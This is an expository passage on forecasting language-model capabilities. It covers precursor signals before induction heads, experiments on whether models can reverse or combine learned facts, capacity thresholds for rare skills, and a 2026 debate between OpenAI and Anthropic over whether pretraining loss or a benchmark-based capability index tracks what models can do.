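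The fixed interval changes with the training settings. When Howe halved the size of each adjustment to the parameters, the gap between precursor and ability became 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs with various settings, the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded, so an alarm at step 5,500 would put the ability at about step 6,545. Howe tested a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times on five runs with a new setting, and all five fell inside it. The ratio holds across more settings than the fixed interval, but its forecasts are much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the range runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is nearly as wide as the spread among the original 30 runs.

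The precursor also came before induction in public language models that Howe did not train, namely Pythia and two generations of OLMo. One OLMo model clearly had the precursor after a billion tokens but still could not copy repeated text. However, Howe examined only one run of each model, so this evidence can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds.

### Knowing what to look for

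Howe could make these forecasts only because earlier researchers had studied induction in finished models and identified the head it depends on. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows of a precursor. A developer who wanted to use the method would have to name the ability, find its precursor, and check for false alarms by training models that lack the ability. A precursor found in small models also might not predict the ability in much larger ones.

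The method can therefore predict when an ability will appear only if researchers already know what that ability is. It can't warn of a kind of reasoning that nobody has thought of, because researchers would have no mechanism to study and no signal to watch. Varma's theory predicted behaviour that nobody had yet observed, but only in a task where researchers already understood the two competing ways of solving it.

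A more general signal would avoid this problem, and Howe tested one in networks that show grokking. It used no knowledge of the right answers and at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it gave false alarms in new runs, and it turned out that it had mainly detected Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of the new ability.

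## Does having more facts bring the ability to combine them?

If a system's abilities grow about as steadily as its loss falls, a system that knows more facts should also be better at combining them. But if new abilities have specific causes, a system could collect any number of facts without combining them until the right conditions hold. Researchers can test this with invented facts, because they then know everything the model has read.

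### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's disease, the blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical articles that hardly ever cited each other. One reported that these patients often have thick blood and sticky platelets. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less sticky. Swanson could find no article proposing fish oil as a treatment, so he proposed it himself, based only on his reading. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped some patients tolerate cold for longer, though not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

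A library of a million documents contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of documents (1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2). Checking 1,000 pairs a second would take about 16 years. Doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If one pair in a billion contained a discovery like Swanson's, a million documents would contain 500 discoveries and ten million would contain 50,000.

A system that can combine what it reads therefore gains much more from extra reading than one that can only recall it. This is the best reason to expect large changes from combining facts. But the arithmetic doesn't show that reading more will give a system that ability.

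### What a network stores and what it can retrieve

The number of facts a network can store is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained language models on their biographies. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits (yes-or-no choices), and specifying everything in a biography except the name takes about 48 bits. Well-trained networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters could store these details for roughly four million people.

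A network had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit. When the training data contained seven parts junk to one part useful text, networks exposed to each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Starting each useful passage with a special token reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, because the network learned which text was worth remembering. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews later estimates of storage, which range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

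Storage is therefore about as predictable as loss, but a network may be unable to use what it has stored. In an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained networks on one biography each of 100,000 invented people. The networks could recite the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people. When asked the same questions about the other half, the networks got only 9.7 percent right. Networks trained on five biographies of each person, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, got 96.6 percent right.

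Measurements inside the networks explain the difference. In the single biographies, the employer always came after the birth date, city, university and subject. A network trained on these had linked the employer to the sentences before it, so it could not retrieve the employer from the person's name alone. A network trained on varied biographies had linked every fact to the name. Using a larger network did not solve the problem, even after it had seen each single biography 1,350 times. Including varied biographies of some people did help the network answer questions about others who had only one.

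These experiments are from before 2025, but they show why a count of stored facts is a poor basis for predicting understanding. Whether a model could combine the facts depended on how the text presented them, which a developer could measure before training.

### Facts that work in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", then gave it descriptions and asked for the names. The largest version got 96.7 percent right when the description had come first in training. For other facts, where the name had come first, it almost never produced the right name, and gave it no higher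 a probability than a random one. Smaller versions failed too, and so did a version trained on over ten times as many examples.

The model can reverse a fact if the fact is in the prompt. The failure affects only facts that the model has to recall from training. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

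Training on more text doesn't reliably solve the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. They also trained models on text with the word order reversed, which helped a great deal.

Swanson's discovery needed a reversal of this kind. Someone who starts with Raynaud's disease and learns that it involves thick blood must next ask what thins blood, but the articles start with fish oil and describe its effects.

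A model may learn to answer reversed questions without linking a fact to its reverse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. On a test with invented celebrities, one such method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45 percent, and another raised it to 86 percent. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two different facts, which suggests that the models stored a separate entry for each direction. This evidence is tentative, because the researchers looked for simple relationships between the entries and could have missed a more complicated one.

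Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, had more success by adding sentences that contain no information, such as "the name of Alice is Alice", to the training text. This raised a model with a billion parameters from near zero to 50 percent on reversed questions, so a model can gain a new ability without learning any new facts. They also proved why this can work in a network with one layer, assuming that it represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". A network trained only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every candidate the same score when asked for Bob's wife. The added sentences change the solution that training reaches, so that the right name scores highest.

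### Combining two facts

A model that has learned that Anna is married to Ben and that Ben was born in Lisbon has to connect the two facts through Ben to work out where Anna's spouse was born. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues studied this in small transformers trained on an invented world, with 20 basic facts about each thing in it. The training data also included some sentences that combined two facts, and the researchers tested the transformers on combinations they had left out.

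The networks showed grokking, moving from memorising to answering new combinations of facts. Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of combined sentences to basic facts from 3.6 to 18, and the shift happened sooner at higher ratios. Adding more facts at the same ratio made little difference to the timing.

A rough calculation suggests why the ratio of combined sentences to basic facts matters more than the total number of facts. A transformer uses its layers in order, so to combine facts it needs the birthplaces stored in layers after those that identify the spouse as Ben. It therefore needs something like a second copy of its facts. With 40,000 basic facts and a ratio of 10, the second copy adds 40,000 entries, while memorising every combined sentence would add 400,000. With ten times as many facts and the same ratio, both numbers are ten times larger, so combining still takes a tenth as many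 extra entries as memorising.

This also explains a failure that Wang and colleagues found. A network that had learned to combine facts still could not do so for things that had never served as a link in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, have since studied this in more detail with an eight-layer transformer. They divided the test questions according to which facts had appeared in combined training sentences:

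- If both facts had, the network learned to answer correctly after a delay.
- If only the birthplace had, it improved later still.
- If the birthplace had not, it never improved, although it could answer "where was Ben born?"

By about the fifth layer, the network had identified the spouse as Ben. It then had to look up Ben's birthplace in the remaining layers. But if the birthplace had appeared in training only as a basic fact, the network had learned to find it in the early layers, and the later layers had learned only to pass on the result. When Zhang and colleagues made the network run the same layers twice, so that both steps could use the same store of facts, it learned to answer all these kinds of question.

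Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether the failure also occurs in ordinary English. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a closest friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as "when was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Models trained on the separate facts correctly answered up to 97 percent of questions about a single fact, but only about 1 percent of those that required combining facts. The researchers then added sentences that combined facts about one group of people, in nine different formats and mixtures. The best mixture raised the score on combined questions about this group to 76 percent. The score for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every case.

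Even the 76 percent may overstate what the models learned, since they may have memorized some of the combined answers from the added sentences. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way to combine facts. The score on three-fact questions stayed at 1 or 2 percent for both groups. In a separate comparison, models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all scored about 1 percent on two-fact questions about people who had never appeared in a combined sentence.

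More training can also reduce the ability to combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) taught networks 5,000 facts about each of two separate groups, but gave them sentences combining facts about only one group. A standard transformer correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of the questions that required combining facts about the other group. Zhang and Chen therefore designed a network that runs its layers twice and passes the link between the facts from the first pass to the second as if it were a word in the text. When they trained it to predict only the answers, it solved nearly all of these questions. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its score peaked at an average of 78 percent, then fell, in some runs to as low as 14 percent. During the decline, it could still recall both separate facts.

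### Larger models and real facts

These are small networks trained on artificial data, but models trained on ordinary text can combine many real facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of facts, such as the country where *Hamlet* is set and the capital of that country. The models knew nearly all of the individual facts and could combine about half of the pairs. They often answered with the country, "Denmark", instead of its capital.

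The models may have memorized some of these answers instead of combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions where the subject and the answer might have appeared in the same training text. The best models still combined about 80 percent of the pairs of facts they knew when a country linked the two facts, but only about 5 percent when a year did. This may be because ordinary text often links facts through countries, by mentioning the capital or language of the country where someone was born.

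*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fits this explanation. In its experiments, models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B learned invented facts. They could not combine two of these facts, but they could sometimes combine one with a real fact. A real country has probably served as a link between facts in thousands of training sentences, and an invented person in none.

Making models larger seems to help with only part of the problem. Work reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that larger models show clearer signs of having found the link between two facts, but are hardly any better at using it to look up the second fact.

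All of these tests require the model to answer immediately. A model that first writes "Anna's husband is Ben" then only has to recall a single fact, Ben's birthplace. Writing out the steps removes much of the difficulty when the question makes clear which facts to look up. Swanson's problem is harder because nobody had asked about fish oil, and the reader has to think of the link.

### When scattered evidence does come together

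Another experiment from 2024 seems at first to contradict all this. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unknown one, called only "City 50337". One document might give its distance from London as 344 km, and another its distance from Berlin as 878 km, but none identified the city. Afterwards the models could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country or its food, without writing out any reasoning. In another test, they were fine-tuned on the results of single coin flips, one per document, and could then report whether the coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both became unreliable when the hidden fact was more complicated.

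The likely reason for the difference is that training rewarded this inference. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can predict hundreds of distances more accurately, including ones it has not seen. But a model trained only on separate sentences about Anna and Ben gains nothing during training from being able to combine them, because its error on "Anna married Ben" is the same either way.

If this is right, a forecaster should ask how much learning a connection would reduce a model's error on its training text. Learning a scientific theory that explains thousands of measurements would reduce it a lot. Learning a link like Swanson's, which no text mentions, would barely reduce it. A forecaster can't use this reasoning to predict when a model will find the theory, or whether it can.

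### Rare skills need room

A useful connection may still be too rare for a model to learn. In 2025 Xinran Gu and colleagues trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. At a certain model size, the models went abruptly from memorising almost none of the biographies to memorising most of them. For a model of fixed size, the proportion of biographies in the text had a similar threshold, below which even much longer training hardly helped.

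Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for storage in the network. Each additional bit used for web text reduces the error by less than the one before. Learning a biography reduces the error by about the same amount, however many the network already knows. The network therefore uses its storage for web text until the next bit would reduce the error more if used for biographies, and then it starts to learn them in large numbers.

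The threshold is predictable because the benefit from web text declines in a regular way as the network grows. In Hoffmann's formula, the error due to limited size is A/Nᵃ for a network with N parameters, so the benefit of adding one more parameter is proportional to 1/Nᵃ⁺¹. With the corrected exponent, 0.348, a network ten times as large should learn facts about 22 times rarer (10^1.348). Gu and colleagues found that the threshold followed a power law in model size.

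Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out a similar theory for skills. In their simplified network, the value of learning a feature is its importance multiplied by how often the task appears, and a network with room for N features learns the N most valuable ones. Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one 5 percent, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on:

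| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task. A network with room for five also starts to learn the rare task, because 0.050 is greater than 0.038. More data in the same proportions would not help the smaller network.

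Huang and colleagues then tested this idea in OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, one of which was to compare tokens by a hidden order. The most frequent examples appeared about 1,000 times per batch (the texts a model processes between adjustments), and the rarest once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks well enough to solve new examples.

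The small models forgot what they learned. Each rare example changed them slightly in the right direction, but adjustments for common text undid the change before the next one appeared. This interference was much weaker in larger models. Models also did worse when given 100 examples together every 100 batches than when given one example in every batch, even though the total was the same.

Making a task more frequent in a small model's training data can therefore partly substitute for adding parameters. Adding a lot of text about other things has the opposite effect, because the rare skill then makes up a smaller share of the data.

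Developers also have to choose how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. In 2025 Nicholas Roberts and colleagues found that a larger model was the better use of compute for knowledge questions, and more data was the better use for programming tasks. The division that is best for knowledge may therefore not be best for reasoning.

### What researchers foresaw and what surprised them

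Researchers found most of these effects before they had a theory of them. Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as surprising, and Allen-Zhu and Li discovered it independently at about the same time. Nobody seems to have predicted Wang's ratio or Gu's thresholds either.

Predictions have worked better since researchers began to understand the causes. Wang and colleagues explained why a network can't combine facts about things that never served as links. Others could then expect the same failure in new settings, and Karmim and colleagues found it in English sentences about people. Huang and colleagues used their theory to predict which tasks small models would miss, then confirmed the general pattern in real language models. Zhang and Chen made a prediction before running an experiment in which the network passed the link to its second pass in a form other than a word, and the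 result agreed with their account.

These predictions mostly cover whether a change will come and in which area. Gu's power law also gives the size at which it will come. None of them predicts what a model will discover once it can combine facts, just as nobody could have identified fish oil by counting the pairs of documents in a medical library.

### Telling knowledge apart from size

Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together, so comparing successive models can't show which of the two brings the ability to combine facts. A better experiment would separately vary the model's size, the amount of training text, and the number of sentences in that text that combine facts.

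Researchers could train networks with 10 million, 100 million and a billion parameters on facts about 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 invented people. By Allen-Zhu and Li's rule, even the smallest network could store facts about roughly 350,000 people, so lack of space could not explain a failure. All the training texts would be the same length and state each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, with unrelated text filling the rest. Adding people would then replace unrelated text without making any fact rarer. The texts would include no sentences that combine facts, a few, or many, and half of the people would never appear in those sentences. Ten seeds for each of the 27 combinations would make 270 runs.

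The researchers would then ask combined questions about the people they had kept out, counting only cases where the network could correctly state each fact on its own. If more knowledge brings the ability to combine facts, then among networks of the same size, scores should rise with the number of people. If size brings it, scores should rise with the number of parameters when the facts stay the same. If scores rise only when there are more combined sentences, the cause is the makeup of the text. Extra runs with different amounts of unrelated filler text would check that the filler was not responsible.

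Parts of this experiment have already been done. Wang and colleagues added facts without changing the ratio, Karmim and colleagues changed the size without changing the facts, and neither change made much difference. For standard networks with fewer than a billion parameters, the makeup of the text is therefore probably the best predictor, although these networks might still score near zero on questions about people who never appear in combined sentences. Predicting what happens in a model trained on most of the internet is much harder. Ordinary documents often mention related facts near each other, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this can replace explicit combined sentences.

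## Does one measure of learning settle what a system can do?

Experiments with invented facts can vary one thing at a time, but a developer can't do that with a model that takes months to train. Inferring the model's abilities from a single number would be much easier. Pretraining loss is the obvious candidate, because developers already measure it and can forecast it well. But loss is an average over all tokens, so it may change very little when a model gains a new ability, such as combining two facts. Researchers have therefore had to check whether models with equal loss have equal abilities.

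### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Models can reach the same loss with different combinations of size and training text. The corrected version of Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and the same loss for a model half that size trained on 48 billion tokens. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested whether such models also do equally well on downstream tasks. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests that included trivia, exam questions and mathematics word problems.

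Size made hardly any difference to the scores of models with equal loss. On each test, models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve of score against loss. So did 28 smaller models trained from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Scores read from published graphs of Meta's LLaMA models mostly lined up too, except for the largest model early in its training.

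On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were exam questions and word problems, each in English and in Chinese. On these, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that smoother scoring removes such jumps, so Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but this is little evidence of learning, because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. If the squared errors on all four options are added up, a model that puts 0.7 on one option at random and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores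 0.75. None of the models did better than 0.75 before the threshold.

This is good evidence that some thresholds are real, but Du and colleagues found this one by looking at finished curves. Nothing in the flat part of a curve indicated that the rise would begin at 2.2. They were surprised that four such different tests shared a threshold, and the only explanation they suggested was that these tests are harder than the rest.

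The result is still useful to forecasters. Once one model has passed the threshold, they can use a scaling law to estimate how much training a model of any other size will need to pass it. This makes later appearances of the ability fairly predictable as long as the training text stays the same, though the first still comes as a surprise.

### The same loss from different text

Developers often change the training text, and Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that this matters more than almost anything else. They compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one feature of the training at a time. For each setting they fitted a curve of this form:

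test loss = K · (text loss − E₁)ᵏ + E₂

Text loss is the average error on ordinary held-out text, and test loss is the average error on the correct answers to test questions. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values these losses can reach with the given training text, and K and k set the shape of the curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, the length of text it takes in at once or the training settings hardly moved it, and neither did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of earlier text instead of using attention.

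The figures below are for models with about 420 million parameters after training on 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for their educational value, C4 is a broader collection of web pages, and the Pile mixes many kinds of source.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on five tests | Loss on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
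| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama (transformer) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The models trained on the Pile predicted ordinary text best but did much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. On exam questions, the gap between the two Mamba models is 2.37, which means the FineWeb-Edu model typically gave the right answer about 11 times as much probability as the Pile model did.

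How well loss predicts test performance also depends on the held-out text. On educational web pages, the FineWeb-Edu Mamba model had the lowest loss of the three (2.90, against 3.32 and 3.31), which correctly suggested that it would do best on the tests. On text from the Pile, its loss was 4.02 and the Pile model's was 2.75, which would have wrongly suggested that the Pile model would do better.

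These models were small, and a lower loss on correct answers doesn't show that a model can pick them. Mamba never beat chance on one set of science questions, although the formula fit its loss on those questions well. But the result is consistent with the experiments on combining facts, where the makeup of the text also mattered more than the model's size.

### What appeared at each level of loss

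In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development based partly on loss. To support the proposal, Pachocki released the company's own figures, going back to GPT-3.5. They show each model's loss on OpenAI's internal code:

| Loss | Perplexity | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
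| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | converse fluently |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | reason productively by writing out steps |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | produce groundbreaking mathematics |

The improvement looks tiny, even in perplexity. These losses are far below those Hoffmann's formula predicts, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Of the five questions a forecast may answer, this one covers whether a change will come and at what scale. Pachocki also thinks a sudden advance is plausible in deep learning research itself, perhaps as early as 2027, but bases this on an analogy with mathematics and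 would not have reached it from the loss figures alone.

The levels in the table are also less exact than they look, because they are the losses of the particular models that OpenAI built. If GPT-3.5 could not reason productively in steps and GPT-4 could, the ability might have arrived at any loss between 0.99 and 0.91. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, also questions whether the fall in loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

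### Four weaknesses that Pachocki accepts

Pachocki lists four problems with using loss as a shared measure. One is that training and test text differ between companies, so their figures are hard to compare.

Loss also doesn't directly measure any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions a related warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the right option a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two. Its average loss is only 0.19, but it gets two questions wrong.

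Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. A model can solve far harder problems by writing out its reasoning, but this doesn't reduce its average error in predicting the next token of text written by others.

The last problem is that nobody knows the floor for this code, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have. The gap between a model's loss and the floor is what the model still has to learn, so a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 could be a modest step or a huge one. The table uses three made-up floors. Its last column assumes that the gap shrinks with compute at the rate in Hoffmann's corrected formula, which may not hold for OpenAI's models.

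| Floor | Excess at 0.76 | Excess at 0.69 | Share of the excess removed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 19% | 3 times as much |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 44% | 25 times as much |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 70% | 860 times as much |

Predicting when models will reach 0.69 therefore requires a good estimate of the floor. Better training methods could also let models reach 0.69 with much less compute than the table suggests.

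Pachocki expects loss to seem to improve more slowly as it nears the lowest achievable value, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. This is plausible. In code, for example, a model learns early to close brackets, which helps with almost every line, and the errors that remain late in training may be mostly on the few tokens that depend on what a program is for. But the claim is hard to test, because nobody can tell how close a model is to the lowest achievable loss without knowing what that loss is.

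### How a capability index works

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied to Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also compares loss with a capability index, a single score computed from a model's results on many benchmarks.

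A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks to compare about 200 models. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, and that each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside correct guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

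score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 should score 27, 50 and 73 percent. On an easier benchmark, with difficulty 120 and the same slope, the model at 140 should score 88 percent. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

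The research group Epoch AI, which publishes such an index, explains that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to models completing tasks roughly twice as long, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, and developers can train a model to do well on particular ones. A more important fault here is that a model's score won't change if it acquires a kind of reasoning that none of the benchmarks test.

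### Equal loss with unequal abilities

The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
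| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about that organisation, Anthropic added many internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The two versions still give these models similar scores. Epoch AI's scores are 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3.

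GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that would mean o3 can complete tasks about 20 times as long. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3, the most capable of them, so ranking these models by loss would not rank them by capability.

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of this. Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, which then makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more probable. Suppose a pretrained model can either guess at once, which works 1 percent of the time, or work through a problem in steps and check them, which works 60 percent of the time. Most text on the internet gives answers without showing how anyone reached them, so the model takes the careful approach in only 5 percent of its attempts and succeeds in about 4 percent overall. If reinforcement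 learning raises the share of careful attempts to 95 percent, the model succeeds about 57 percent of the time, although it hasn't got better at either approach and its pretraining loss is the same as before.

Real models also get better at the steps themselves, and o1 and o3 write out much longer reasoning than GPT-4o does. By contrast, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase in pretraining that OpenAI soon retired, while the company's main effort moved to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of what the models learned to do in that time.

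The index did reflect the change. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reinforcement learning may not fully explain the faster rise, because Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models appeared.

Kaplan's figures don't contradict Du's, because Du and colleagues compared pretrained models that had learned from the same text and had no further training, whereas Kaplan compares finished products. Loss can be an excellent guide to what a pretrained model can do even if it is much less useful for judging the product the company eventually releases.

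### Is the shape of the curve real?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published loss curves, but their values can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, as Kaplan notes, each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. For example, one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. The units differ because each company has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token will be 0.80 and 1.00.

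Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove this difference, giving 0.20 for both models. Mowshowitz reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested such a measure. Microsoft could already compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's, because the models use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. Microsoft's model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Going by Mayilvahanan's results, similar losses don't mean that the two models can do the same things, unless their training text was also similar.

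Even the shape of OpenAI's curve may be misleading. It is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then falls steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. According to Mowshowitz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. With a small test set, a few unusual files can shift the average considerably.

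OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859 in the old units. A real improvement of about 0.05 since GPT-4 would then have looked like one of less than 0.01, and the change of tokenizer would explain part of the flat stretch. It could not explain the steep fall two years later. OpenAI could settle most of this by measuring every model's error per character on several large collections of text that were not in any model's training data. If the curve had the same shape on all of them, there would be much less reason for Ord's worry.

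### What a system could be brought to do

Pachocki's reply to Kaplan's table is that pretraining creates abilities and later training only brings them out. On this view, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have about the same potential, and OpenAI brought out more of it in o3. The history gives this some support, since GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning, and Pachocki says this led OpenAI to train for it deliberately. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, barely higher than o3's, so GPT-4 may have had the potential to do much of what o3 could do, two years before anyone knew how to bring it out.

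Kaplan also concedes, according to IT之家, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A benchmark that marks only final answers would not distinguish such a model from one that needs several pages of working.

The idea of potential can be used to explain any result. If a model gains an ability after pretraining, a defender can always say that the ability was there all along. But reinforcement learning can create abilities. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, without reading any text, so it had no pretraining loss. The claim is worth testing only if it specifies how much later training the model gets.

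A fair test would compare models pretrained on text from the same corpus to several levels of loss. Each level would include a small model trained on more text and a large one trained on less. Researchers would train all of them on the same problems with the same amount of reinforcement learning, then increase that amount in stages, with several seeds for each model. If loss measures potential, small and large models with equal loss should improve together, and models with lower loss should stay ahead at every stage. If large models improved more than small ones with the same loss, or models with higher loss caught up after more reinforcement learning, then potential would depend on something important besides loss.

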